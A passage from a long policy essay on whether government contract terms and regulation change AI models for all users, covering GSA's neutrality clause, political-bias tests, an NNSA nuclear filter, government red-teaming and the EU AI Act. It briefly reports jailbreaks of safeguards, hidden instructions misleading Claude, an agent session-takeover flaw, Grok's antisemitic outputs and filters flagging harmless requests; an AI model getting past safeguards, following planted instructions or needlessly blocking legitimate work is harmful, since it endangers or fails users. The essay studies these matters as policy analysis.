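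The other provision reserved any model customised under the contract for the government's exclusive use. A vendor that fine-tuned a more accurate model for an agency could not have used it for anyone else without written permission. Nor could it have used the agency's prompts to improve its general models. These terms protect confidential information, but they would also have stopped other customers from benefiting from work the government paid for. The June draft still gave the government ownership of custom work.

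### Notice of weaker guardrails

The seven-day notice is the closest the clause comes to a general safety requirement. A vendor must tell the government about a material change that weakens the model's guardrails, increases bias or makes its answers less truthful. The vendor may still make the change, and only the government has a right to be told.

Even so, the notice could help other users indirectly. A vendor has to test an update to know whether it has weakened the guardrails. If the government uses the same weights as everyone else, that test covers everyone's model. Some vendors might fix a problem before release to avoid reporting it. But frontier developers already test new models, so the extra benefit is probably small unless the government starts questioning vendors closely about the notices.

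The terms could also spread if other buyers copy them into their own contracts. The clause combines notice of model changes with early access to the replacement model and the buyer's right to run its own tests. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that private companies ask for the same combination when they renew a contract. This resembles one country copying another's law, because each new buyer would get the protection by asking for it. Zava is one blogger, and there is no sign yet that companies have followed the advice.

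### The question about other governments' rules

The March draft also required contractors to disclose, within 30 days of winning a contract, whether anyone had modified or configured the model to comply with rules other than the US federal government's. GSA kept a version of this requirement in June. The budget office's memo has a similar optional question, which covers US states as well as foreign countries.

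The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, asked GSA to delete the requirement. It argued that companies generally design AI products to comply with the rules of the US and other jurisdictions at once, because one product is easier to sell across many markets. A feature such as human oversight may reflect industry practice, customers' wishes and several laws, so a vendor can't easily say which rule led to it.

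That argument is useful evidence on whether requirements spread, although it comes from a group with an interest in the answer. It suggests that other jurisdictions' rules shape the products vendors sell in the United States. It also shows why even the company that built a feature can have trouble identifying its source.

The question could discourage such spread. If a vendor expects a federal agency to count a change made for Europe or California against it, the vendor has a reason to keep that change out of the version it sells to the government. The disclosure adds to c in the cost condition. So far this is only a possibility, because vendors have to disclose such changes but are not forbidden to make them.

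### Contractors that do not control the model

Agencies often buy AI from resellers or from software companies that use another firm's model. Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have had to certify that its AI supplier complied with the March draft, although it gets the model under a standard online agreement that it can't negotiate.

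The rule would change the general model in a case like this only if the small company persuaded the developer to change it. The Business Software Alliance argued that contractors usually lack the leverage to do so, and pointed out that the publisher of an open-weight model may have no contract with them. Palantir, which sells platforms that run other companies' models, urged GSA to withdraw the rule. A coalition of contractors told the agency that its members cannot "guarantee model neutrality" (Will 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

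Nvidia argued that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship". The final text largely does this, since the contractor must pass the clause on only to subcontractors that handle government data. This is fairer to open-weight developers, but a developer whose model runs entirely on someone else's servers may have no duty under the clause, and so no reason to train the model differently.

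The Business Software Alliance, which represents vendors, also argued that "neutral" and "nonpartisan" are too vague to turn into technical measures, and that no developer can guarantee the accuracy of a system whose answers depend partly on chance. It asked GSA to require "commercially reasonable efforts" and to use public benchmarks instead of secret ones. GSA adopted a similar standard of effort but kept its right to test. Some companies had warned that without such concessions they might sell to the government through other agencies' contracts.

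The clause now covers purchases of chatbots, AI agents and office tools in which an LLM is a material feature, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. GSA planned to add the clause to its main supplier contracts on November 6. A formal rulemaking will follow, and vendors will be able to comment again.

### One model or two

Within days of the order's signing, Government Executive's *Trump’s order to remove ‘woke’ AI from government may have ‘downstream impacts’* (2025) predicted that it would affect the whole industry because the government buys so much. A former senior AI official told the outlet that companies might instead create a compliant model for agencies and a separate one for everyone else.

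The argument for giving everyone one model is that political slant comes partly from training data and post-training, and training twice is expensive. As an invented example, suppose a vendor has 500 million users. If a separate neutral version required a second training run for $500 million, the vendor would give everyone the neutral model as long as doing so cost less than $1 per user. The threshold would fall to 5 cents if the separate version needed only an extra round of post-training for $25 million, and to a hundredth of a cent if it needed only a system prompt that cost $50,000 to write and test.

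In July 2025, two weeks before the order, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic comments after an update that instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The incident suggests that instructions, the cheapest method, can greatly change the politics a model expresses, so a vendor can probably also use them to make a model sound more neutral for a single customer. Instructions may not remove subtler bias, such as which facts a model mentions first.

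Vendors say separate versions are a burden. The Business Software Alliance warned that the June draft's 30-day notice before planned changes would effectively require a "bespoke government-specific product version". That could well be true of software updated daily. But OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon already maintain separate configurations or clouds for agencies, so they have paid much of the fixed cost. GSA's March draft also called for testing the system "as deployed and configured for government users", so a separate version could have passed.

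Other users' preferences are harder to estimate. A company with customers in both parties loses business if its model lectures supporters of one of them, so c for ordinary even-handedness may be close to zero or negative. But the order also describes concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of DEI. A model that avoided those subjects would annoy many users and be less useful to researchers and to companies in other countries. A vendor asked to avoid them would have good reason to limit the change to the government's system prompt. The parts of the rule most likely to reach all users are therefore those that vendors already had a commercial reason to adopt.

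### The government's share of vendors' revenue

Federal agencies were a small source of income for AI companies when the order came out. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to provide their chatbots to agencies for $1. The Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 2% of the company's annualised revenue, which Anthropic put at more than $5 billion that August. Much of the work under that agreement was probably on national security systems, which the budget office's memo exempts.

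At that share, if a change to the general model had driven away 2% of other customers' spending, Anthropic would have lost as much revenue as the whole agreement brought in. Companies presumably accepted the $1 deals in the hope of larger sales later.

The federal government has since become a bigger customer, but the $1.5 billion in sales implied by Anthropic's October 2026 discount includes sales to state and local governments, which the order does not bind. That amount is also small compared with what the company spends on computing. Baker Botts warned that the March terms could make federal sales uneconomic for companies that earn only a fraction of their revenue from them. If the leading developers stopped selling to the government, agencies would have to buy from less capable ones.

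The government can influence AI companies through more than revenue, as the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic showed. A company may also want to avoid public attacks by officials. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of pushing liberal ideology. Fear of such attacks could lead a company to change its general model, since critics can test the public version themselves. But that change would result mainly from political pressure rather than the contract terms.

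### Two tests of political bias

In the months after the order, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test of political bias that used an AI model to grade the answers.

OpenAI's test, from October 2025, has about 500 questions on 100 topics. For each topic there are five wordings, from a charged liberal one to a charged conservative one. The grader looks for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's view;
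- amplifying the user's political slant;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering only one side when several are legitimate;
- refusing political questions without a good reason.

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use showed any political bias. That figure is low partly because most conversations have nothing to do with politics.

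Anthropic's test, published on November 13, uses pairs of requests, such as one for an essay in favour of one party's health policy and one for the same essay in favour of the other party's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether the model answered both with equal depth, engagement and quality. The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, and the score is the share of pairs that the model handled evenly. Roytburg (2025) reports the results below in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating*, and the release dates add some context.

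| Model | General release | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 (Meta) | April 2025 | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | June 2025 | 97% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 9, 2025 | 96% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 7, 2025 | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | September 29, 2025 | 94% |

The small differences between the top scores mean little, because Anthropic ran the test on its own model and used that same model as the grader, although it got broadly similar results when GPT-5 did the grading. The companies also give their models different system prompts and settings, which makes a fair comparison difficult. OpenAI's figures measure something else, so they can't be combined with Anthropic's.

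Both tests also measure neutrality more than truth. Equal treatment is a reasonable goal for questions of values, such as how high taxes should be, but on a question of fact one side may be wrong. A model that defended both sides of a factual question equally well could score highly while misleading the user. A vendor could therefore improve its score on the order's second principle, neutrality, while doing worse on the first, truth-seeking.

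### Why the dates do not show that the order worked

Trump signed the order in July, and the two tests followed in October and November, but the models' release dates suggest that the order didn't make them more neutral. The two models with the highest scores were already on the market when he signed it. OpenAI released GPT-5 only 15 days later, so it must have done nearly all the training before then. Vendors could have adjusted system prompts afterwards, but the order can't have had much influence on the weights of any of these models except perhaps Claude Sonnet 4.5.

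Anthropic says it has trained Claude to be even-handed since early 2024. Fortune corrected an earlier version of Roytburg's article that had got the timing and motive wrong. Anthropic was defending itself against accusations of bias, so it had a reason to stress the early date. A February 2024 post about elections gives its account some support because it mentions testing for bias, though that work was mainly about election misuse.

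Google's experience also suggests that vendors had reasons to act other than the order. One of the order's main examples is an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures. Google's generator had drawn America's founding fathers and Nazi soldiers as Black. After public ridicule, Google stopped it from producing pictures of people in February 2024, before the government had a neutrality rule.

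The order may have had more influence on the decision to publish testing methods. Both companies had tested for bias before, but they released detailed methods when agencies were about to start asking for them. Anthropic also described changes to Claude's system prompt, which now includes instructions to avoid unsolicited political opinions and use neutral terms. Those instructions apply to everyone who uses the Claude app. Without the order, Anthropic might have added them later or with less publicity.

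Vendors may have influenced the government as well. Four weeks after Anthropic published its test, the budget office's memo gave "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics" as an example of a method agencies could ask about. Other researchers had already used paired prompts, so this could be a coincidence.

Newer models have replaced all five in the table. To measure the rule's effect on the newer models, a researcher could ask the government and public versions of each one the same questions. If only the government version had become more neutral, the rule would have worked without spreading. If both had changed, the researcher would still need to compare them with models from developers that don't sell to agencies. GSA has given itself the right to run such tests on the government's versions, but the March draft did not require it to publish the results.

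### The dispute over the rule

Defenders of the order argue that the government has a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideology. Officials may use a model to summarise evidence or draft advice, and a hidden slant could affect decisions about people who never see the model. The order also leaves vendors free to choose their own methods and sell different products elsewhere. A senior White House official told reporters that the aim was to get models designed to be accurate and truthful.

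Critics mostly object to who decides what counts as bias. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who worked in the Biden White House, told Government Executive that the order's ambiguity gives the administration power over what companies' models produce. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, agreed that agencies should test for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) takes its title from the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman, who welcomed the removal of most of the neutrality wording from the clause and called the requirement technically and contractually unworkable.

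An agency can reasonably refuse to buy a chatbot that distorts history, and a contract is less coercive than a law that binds every developer. But a vague standard is more dangerous when the buyer writes the test, can keep it secret and is itself a political actor. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology thinks the final clause leaves less room for political misuse than the drafts did, though an official could still use it to pressure a vendor.

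The government can suspend its use of a model at any time, so an official would not need to prove that the model was biased. A vendor under that pressure could quietly change the system prompt for one agency. The public would keep the old version but might never learn that civil servants were getting different answers.

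## Filters for nuclear and cyberattack requests

In 2025 a US nuclear agency helped Anthropic build a filter that checks ordinary users' conversations for questions about nuclear weapons, and no purchase contract appears to have required it. Government testers have also found flaws in AI products that the developers then fixed for all users. Safeguards against cyberattacks have spread less evenly. Security professionals need many of the answers these safeguards block, so vendors now give selected customers a version with fewer limits.

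### The nuclear filter

A private company has trouble judging which nuclear questions are dangerous, because much of the relevant knowledge is secret. In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the US nuclear stockpile. NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous answers out of Claude in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish questions about building weapons from questions about energy, medicine or policy. NNSA prepared the list at a classification level that allowed sharing, and Anthropic used the list to build a filter.

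Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations and NNSA had to protect its secrets, so neither could share real material for testing. Anthropic instead used example prompts from NNSA to generate more than 300 artificial ones, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. NNSA checked whether the filter's classifications were correct, and Anthropic refined the filter and tried again.

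In this test the filter caught 94.8% of the weapons questions and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its verdicts were correct. Its only errors were the 5.2% of weapons questions it missed, and these made up 3.8% of all prompts, so about 73% of the prompts were weapons questions (0.038 / 0.052). With 300 prompts, only about 80 would have been harmless. A filter that wrongly flags 3.6% of harmless questions would still have roughly a one in twenty chance of getting all 80 right, so the test is weak evidence of how often false alarms would occur in practice.

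Even a low rate of false alarms matters because real weapons questions are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of every 10 million conversations are dangerous, and that the filter catches about 95 of them but wrongly flags one in every thousand harmless conversations. It would then flag about 10,000 harmless conversations.

Anthropic saw false alarms once the filter was running. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, the filter flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The filter also caught some of Anthropic's testers, who were sending dangerous prompts without knowing it was on.

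In August 2025 Anthropic described the filter as an experimental addition that monitored "a percentage of Claude traffic". It did not give the percentage or limit the filter to a particular type of customer. Checking a random sample of conversations can still catch people who try repeatedly. If the filter checked a tenth of conversations, it would catch fewer than a tenth of the dangerous ones, but someone who held 20 such conversations would have about an 86% chance of triggering it at least once. The filter probably does little for Claude Gov, since Anthropic can't see the military's prompts.

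### Whether a purchase led to the nuclear filter

Anthropic calls its cooperation with NNSA voluntary, but government sales were part of the background. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the partners had spent more than a year looking for ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret environments. When NNSA's tests first became public, AI developers were competing for government contracts, and Anthropic had just launched a partnership with Palantir and Amazon's cloud business (Axios, *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, 2024).

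The filter probably exists because both Anthropic and the government wanted to stop members of the public from using Claude to work on weapons. The hope of selling to the government can explain only Anthropic's general willingness to cooperate, because a filter on public conversations adds nothing to a product that runs on classified servers.

Anthropic already had filters for questions about biological weapons and might eventually have built a nuclear one on its own, though probably a worse one. NNSA lowered the development cost in the cost condition by contributing knowledge that Anthropic could not have bought. The cost to other users, c, was also close to zero, because a filter that monitors conversations without blocking them rarely bothers anyone. Because both costs were so low, the government did not need a contract to get the filter to the public.

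Similar filters could also reach other companies' users if those companies choose to build them. Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar filters with NNSA.

### Government testing of new models

In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models for national security risks before release. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements, and the government renegotiated the two older ones, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI often works with its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute.

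The two institutes' best-documented findings date from 2025. CAISI found weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a tool that operates websites on a user's behalf. An attacker could have used them to take control of the agent's session and act as the user on other sites. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company fixed the weaknesses within one business day. UK AISI looked for ways around OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI strengthened them. The institutes also found that hidden instructions could mislead Anthropic's Claude and that some disguised requests got past Anthropic's filters, so the company redesigned part of its filtering.

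These fixes went into the products the public uses. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, described them as "concrete security improvements". The institutes had early access to some systems but also tested products already on sale, so some users used the flawed versions before they were fixed.

Repairs of this kind spread easily. Few customers would want to keep a flaw that lets a stranger take over their session, so c is negative. The testers' share of the credit is harder to judge, because other researchers might have found the same problems later, but attackers might have found them first.

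The developer still decides what to do with the results. The UK institute briefly tested Claude Fable 5's filters before Anthropic released the model in June 2026, and made progress towards a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past a model's safeguards on many different requests. Anthropic disclosed this and released the model anyway. It argued that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and that the aim is to make them slow and expensive enough to catch.

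Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that the American tests have had little influence on what happens to models because neither officials nor companies are legally required to act on them. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* also relays a Wall Street Journal report that officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models. Developers that were not involved in a test can't learn from unpublished reports, which limits how far fixes can spread from one company to another.

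The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence.

### The White House review framework

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), asking officials to design a voluntary review of the most capable models. A developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a passage saying that the order should not be read as creating mandatory licensing or clearance. The tests of models' hacking ability are classified.

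Officials explained the finished framework to companies in August. It covers closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) found that it defines neither condition clearly. During the 30 days before release, a developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and log who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, which makes the results more relevant to the public version but leaves less time to change the weights. A problem found in that last month is more likely to lead to a new filter than to a new training run.

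By its own terms, the framework is not meant to restrict open models after their release. It probably also won't cover developers with less advanced closed models.

The White House had not published the framework by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Participation is voluntary. Without a public text or published results, outsiders can't tell whether a review has led a developer to change a model.

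SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have since made more specific promises under a separate accord signed in September, which The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) also describes as voluntary. In early December they agreed that by the end of the year each would set up an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026).

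The accord gets a commitment to outside audits without a purchase, but a company that misses a deadline doesn't lose a contract either.

### Different access to the same hacking skills

The knowledge that lets someone break into a computer also lets its owner find and fix the weakness. A strict cyberattack filter will therefore hinder many people whose job is to defend computers, whereas a nuclear filter can leave nearly all nuclear engineers unaffected.

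Anthropic first dealt with this by limiting who could use the model. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that defend networks or maintain critical software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. In June it released the next version as two products, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for the selected organisations. Anthropic says both have the same weights. It also planned a third arrangement for biologists.

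| Product at launch | Who could use it | Cyberattack filter | Biology and chemistry filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Everyone | On | On |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Project Glasswing members | Lifted | On |
| Fable 5 for biology (planned) | Selected researchers | On | Lifted |

When one of Fable 5's filters detects a risky request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions in early data. Anthropic set the filters cautiously so that it could release the model sooner, and at first the filters redirected most questions about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones.

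In Anthropic's tests, the cyberattack filter stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking tasks, though these tests did not include attempts to get around the filter. In a programme that paid for discoveries, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text). The identical pricing is consistent with the two models differing only in their filters, although Anthropic also has to pay to vet customers. Azure's adjustable filters work similarly, but here a customer needs Anthropic's approval, and Anthropic consults the US government about expanding access.

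This arrangement complicates the cost condition, in which c is the same for every user. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government contract worth $10 million in profit requires a cyberattack filter in the general product. The filter costs the vendor 10 cents for each of 10 million ordinary users, or $1 million. It also drives away 2,000 security teams worth $20,000 each, or $40 million. The vendor would refuse the contract. But if it could vet and exempt the security teams for $3 million, the total cost would fall to $4 million and the contract would be worth signing.

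Offering a separate version without the filter can help the filter spread to other users, provided that only the few customers who would lose most from it get the exception. If a buyer insisted on the filter for everyone, the vendor might leave it out of the general product. With exceptions, however, the vendor could approve the wrong people, or someone could steal an approved customer's account.

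OpenAI has adopted the same principle. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which began in February 2026, gives security professionals who verify their identity fuller use of its models for defensive work. In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI promises to broaden access to defensive tools for "trusted actors" across society. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the government also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The restriction lasted only until July 9, when OpenAI released the model publicly.

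### The export controls on Fable 5

On June 12, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government banned foreign nationals in the United States and abroad from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The government was concerned about a jailbreak of Fable 5's cyberattack filter that Amazon had reported. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans.

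This is what Bradford calls non-divisibility. Anthropic could easily give different filters to different accounts, but it couldn't sort its users by citizenship overnight, so F was effectively infinite. It might have kept serving Americans if it had had a few months to build a system for checking passports.

Anthropic objected to the ban, arguing that the government's standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if applied to the whole industry (Fortune, 2026). The government cleared Mythos 5 first, although it has fewer filters, presumably because its users were a small group that Anthropic had already vetted. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, and users around the world got the model back the next day.

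By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, according to ICT Business' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models*. It also catches harmless requests for help with coding and debugging more often. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune (2026)).

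Here a government demand did lead to a stricter filter for ordinary users in every country. The dates and both sides' accounts leave little doubt about the cause. But the government was acting as a regulator rather than a buyer, and could stop Anthropic from selling its two best models to anyone. Some extra false alarms were minor compared with losing all those sales, although the same filter would have failed the cost condition if one agency had asked for it in a contract.

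The public may not have gained much safety in return. Tom's Hardware notes that the new filter recognises one kind of prompt and leaves the model's abilities unchanged, so it does nothing about undiscovered jailbreaks. Anthropic's review with the government and Amazon also found that several other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could identify the same software weaknesses.

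### Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data

Moonshot could not have relied on a filter, because it publishes its models' weights and anyone can run them without one. It instead removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on October 23, 2026, publishing the weights on November 4. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

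The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But Kimi K3.1 Pro still scored far higher than its predecessor, which scored 33%. A model can probably learn much of what it needs for hacking from ordinary programming, which Moonshot could not remove without ruining the product. Removing the instructions for a rare pathogen might work better, because a model would have fewer other ways to learn them.

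| | Fable 5's cyberattack filter | Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the safeguard | Everyone except approved customers | Everyone who uses the weights |
| How the vendor makes an exception | Changes an account setting | Trains the model further |
| How an attacker gets around it | Finds a jailbreak or an approved account | Trains the model further |
| How much hacking skill remains in the weights | All of it | Most of it |
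| Whether the vendor can strengthen it after release | Yes, for all users at once | Only in a new model |

The reduction in skill affects every user of Kimi K3.1 Pro equally, including hospitals and banks that want to test their own networks. Moonshot can't restore the skill by changing a setting. Someone with enough expertise and computing power could fine-tune the model on the missing material, so the removal is more effective against casual attackers than well-funded ones.

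Moonshot made the change to limit misuse, and no customer is known to have asked for it. The case therefore shows that a change to training data reaches every user, but not that a buyer could cause one. A government might not want such a change, because its own security agencies would also get the weaker model unless they paid for a version trained on the missing material. Few agencies would give up hacking skill that a rival's model still had.

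The White House framework excludes downloadable models like Kimi K3.1 Pro, although developers can't correct them after release. Anthropic was able to add a filter to Fable 5 within three weeks of the jailbreak report because every request passed through servers that it or its partners controlled. Moonshot has no such control over the copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro that people have already downloaded.

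## Regional versions of AI models

Regulators have more power over vendors than any single customer does, but they often fail to change a product outside their territory. AI vendors have met regional demands with country-specific settings, delayed releases and separate local models, as well as changes for all users. The EU's AI Act will probably affect users elsewhere mainly through its rules on how developers test, document and secure their most capable models, because developers usually train one model for the whole world.

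### Global changes and local versions

A single regulator's order can lead to some changes that apply worldwide and others that apply only in one region or country. After Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI let users everywhere turn off their chat history. But it gave only Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their personal data in training, and it asked only people in Italy to confirm their age. An age check deters some people from signing up, so OpenAI had a reason to limit it to Italy.

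The social network X also mixed global and local limits in January 2026, after people used its chatbot Grok to make sexualised pictures of real women and children. It stopped all users from having the Grok account edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothes. It blocked users from generating new images of real people in such clothes only in places where such images are illegal.

Zach Meyers of the Centre for European Reform, a think tank, gives examples from other products in Competition Policy International's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* (2025).

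| EU demand | What the company did | Where |
|---|---|---|
| A common charger for electronic devices | Apple dropped its own iPhone connector | Worldwide |
| Data protection | Meta offered Facebook and Instagram by paid subscription instead of with targeted advertising | Europe only |
| Fair competition in software | Microsoft made versions of Windows without its own media player or browser | EU only |
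| Fair competition in search | Google changed its listings for comparison shopping sites | EU only |

The iPhone is the only product in the table that would have needed different hardware. Meyers also argues that a company's reputation suffers if it gives Europeans a better service and withholds it from everyone else, but not if it withholds a change that customers dislike or ignore. Few people wanted Windows without a media player, so users outside Europe had little reason to feel cheated. In the cost condition, c is lower if treating other users worse would embarrass the company, and higher if the change would irritate those users.

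A vendor can also use a different model in one country. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said in February 2025 that Apple would use Alibaba's AI in iPhones sold in China. Apple's agreement with Google covers Apple's own foundation models, so a Chinese rule about what Alibaba's model may output need not affect an iPhone owner in Canada. Because Apple uses a model that another company has already trained, F is much lower than the cost of training a second one, at least in a country with a strong AI developer of its own.

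### Late and withheld releases

Sometimes the vendor keeps the product out of the market, at least for a while. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK. Using public sources, GovAI tentatively judged regulation to be the main cause in 56 of 68 cases across the two markets. Data protection law was the biggest obstacle, especially the rules on training with personal data.

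Meta had the highest rate, at about 26% of its releases in the EU. More recently, it staggered the launch of its personal agent Muse, which started in the United States and Canada and reached the EU on December 7, 2026, according to Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026).

A delay doesn't help users elsewhere, who already have the product without the changes the regulator wanted. It also doesn't always mean that the model itself was the problem. Anthropic's web app for Claude 3 Opus reached the EU 71 days late, when it was the highest-ranked model, but European developers could use the same model through the API from the first day. The obstacle must have been in the consumer service, which Anthropic could change without retraining the model.

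The gap between the EU and the UK exists even though their data protection laws are broadly similar. GovAI attributes it to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the rules apply to language models. *AI at Risk in the EU* (Arnal, 2025) likewise blames contradictory interpretations by member states, not the regulation itself. Vendors seem to respond as much to what they expect a regulator to do as to the wording of the law.

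Delays in releasing models in Europe have become rarer. GovAI found no publicly released model that reached the EU or the UK late in the first five months of 2026. It also found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release, though its data end before the EU could enforce the rules on these models. It suggests that American national security policy may now limit Europeans' access to models more than European regulation does, since the June 2026 export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from everyone.

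### What the AI Act requires of developers

The AI Act has separate rules for particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and for "general-purpose AI models", which are roughly the same as foundation models. The rules for models took effect in August 2025, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. The office can demand documents, test models and order a developer to reduce a risk. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

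All developers of these models have documentation and copyright duties. Developers whose models could cause large-scale harm, which the Act calls systemic risk, have further duties. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control among the risks these developers must address.

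| Duty | Developers | Could a developer limit the benefit to the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| Give technical information to authorities and to companies that build on the model | All | Yes, by choosing who receives the documents |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | All | Only with difficulty, where it affects the training data |
| Publish a summary of the training data | All | No, since anyone can read it |
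| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Most capable models | Partly, by adding a filter for European accounts |
| Report serious incidents | Most capable models | Partly, since the reports go to authorities but a repair may reach everyone |
| Protect the model against theft and intrusion | Most capable models | No, if all users share the same weights |

The duty to publish a summary of training data, for example, helps people outside the EU at no extra cost, provided developers comply. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found only one summary from a Chinese company, MiniMax.

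The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a law called the AI Omnibus. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that most duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, will now start in December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices will start in August 2028. The duties for general-purpose models remain in place. The Omnibus also widened the AI Office's supervision and banned, from December 2, 2026, AI tools that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Grok's local limit on such images could therefore have become legally required across the EU even if X had changed nothing elsewhere.

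Other rules apply to the product around the model. Since August 2026, chatbot vendors have had to tell people in the EU that they are talking to a machine, and they can easily limit this notice to Europe. The Act also requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated images, audio, video and text, which may be harder to limit to Europe. The Act can apply to a foreign system when people use its output in the EU, for example when a magazine in Paris publishes a picture that someone generated in Texas. Vendors may find it simpler to mark every picture than to guess where each one will end up, especially since an invisible mark bothers few users.

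### The code of practice and its signatories

Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of the most capable models.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list. TechInformed reported in August 2025 that Meta considered the code too restrictive. Meta must still obey the EU AI Act and prove its compliance another way.

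Under the safety chapter, a developer writes a framework for managing systemic risks and applies it to each model. Before placing a model on the market, the developer must send the AI Office a report on the model's characteristics, its risks and the developer's response to them, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). It can reduce risks by, for example, filtering the training data, making the model's reasoning easier to follow or releasing the model in stages.

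These ways of reducing risk would have very different effects abroad. Filtering the training data would normally affect users everywhere, but a staged release could favour or exclude particular countries. The code therefore lets the developer choose a measure that protects only Europeans. Siegmann and Anderljung expected something similar when they wrote that rules a filter can satisfy would spread little.

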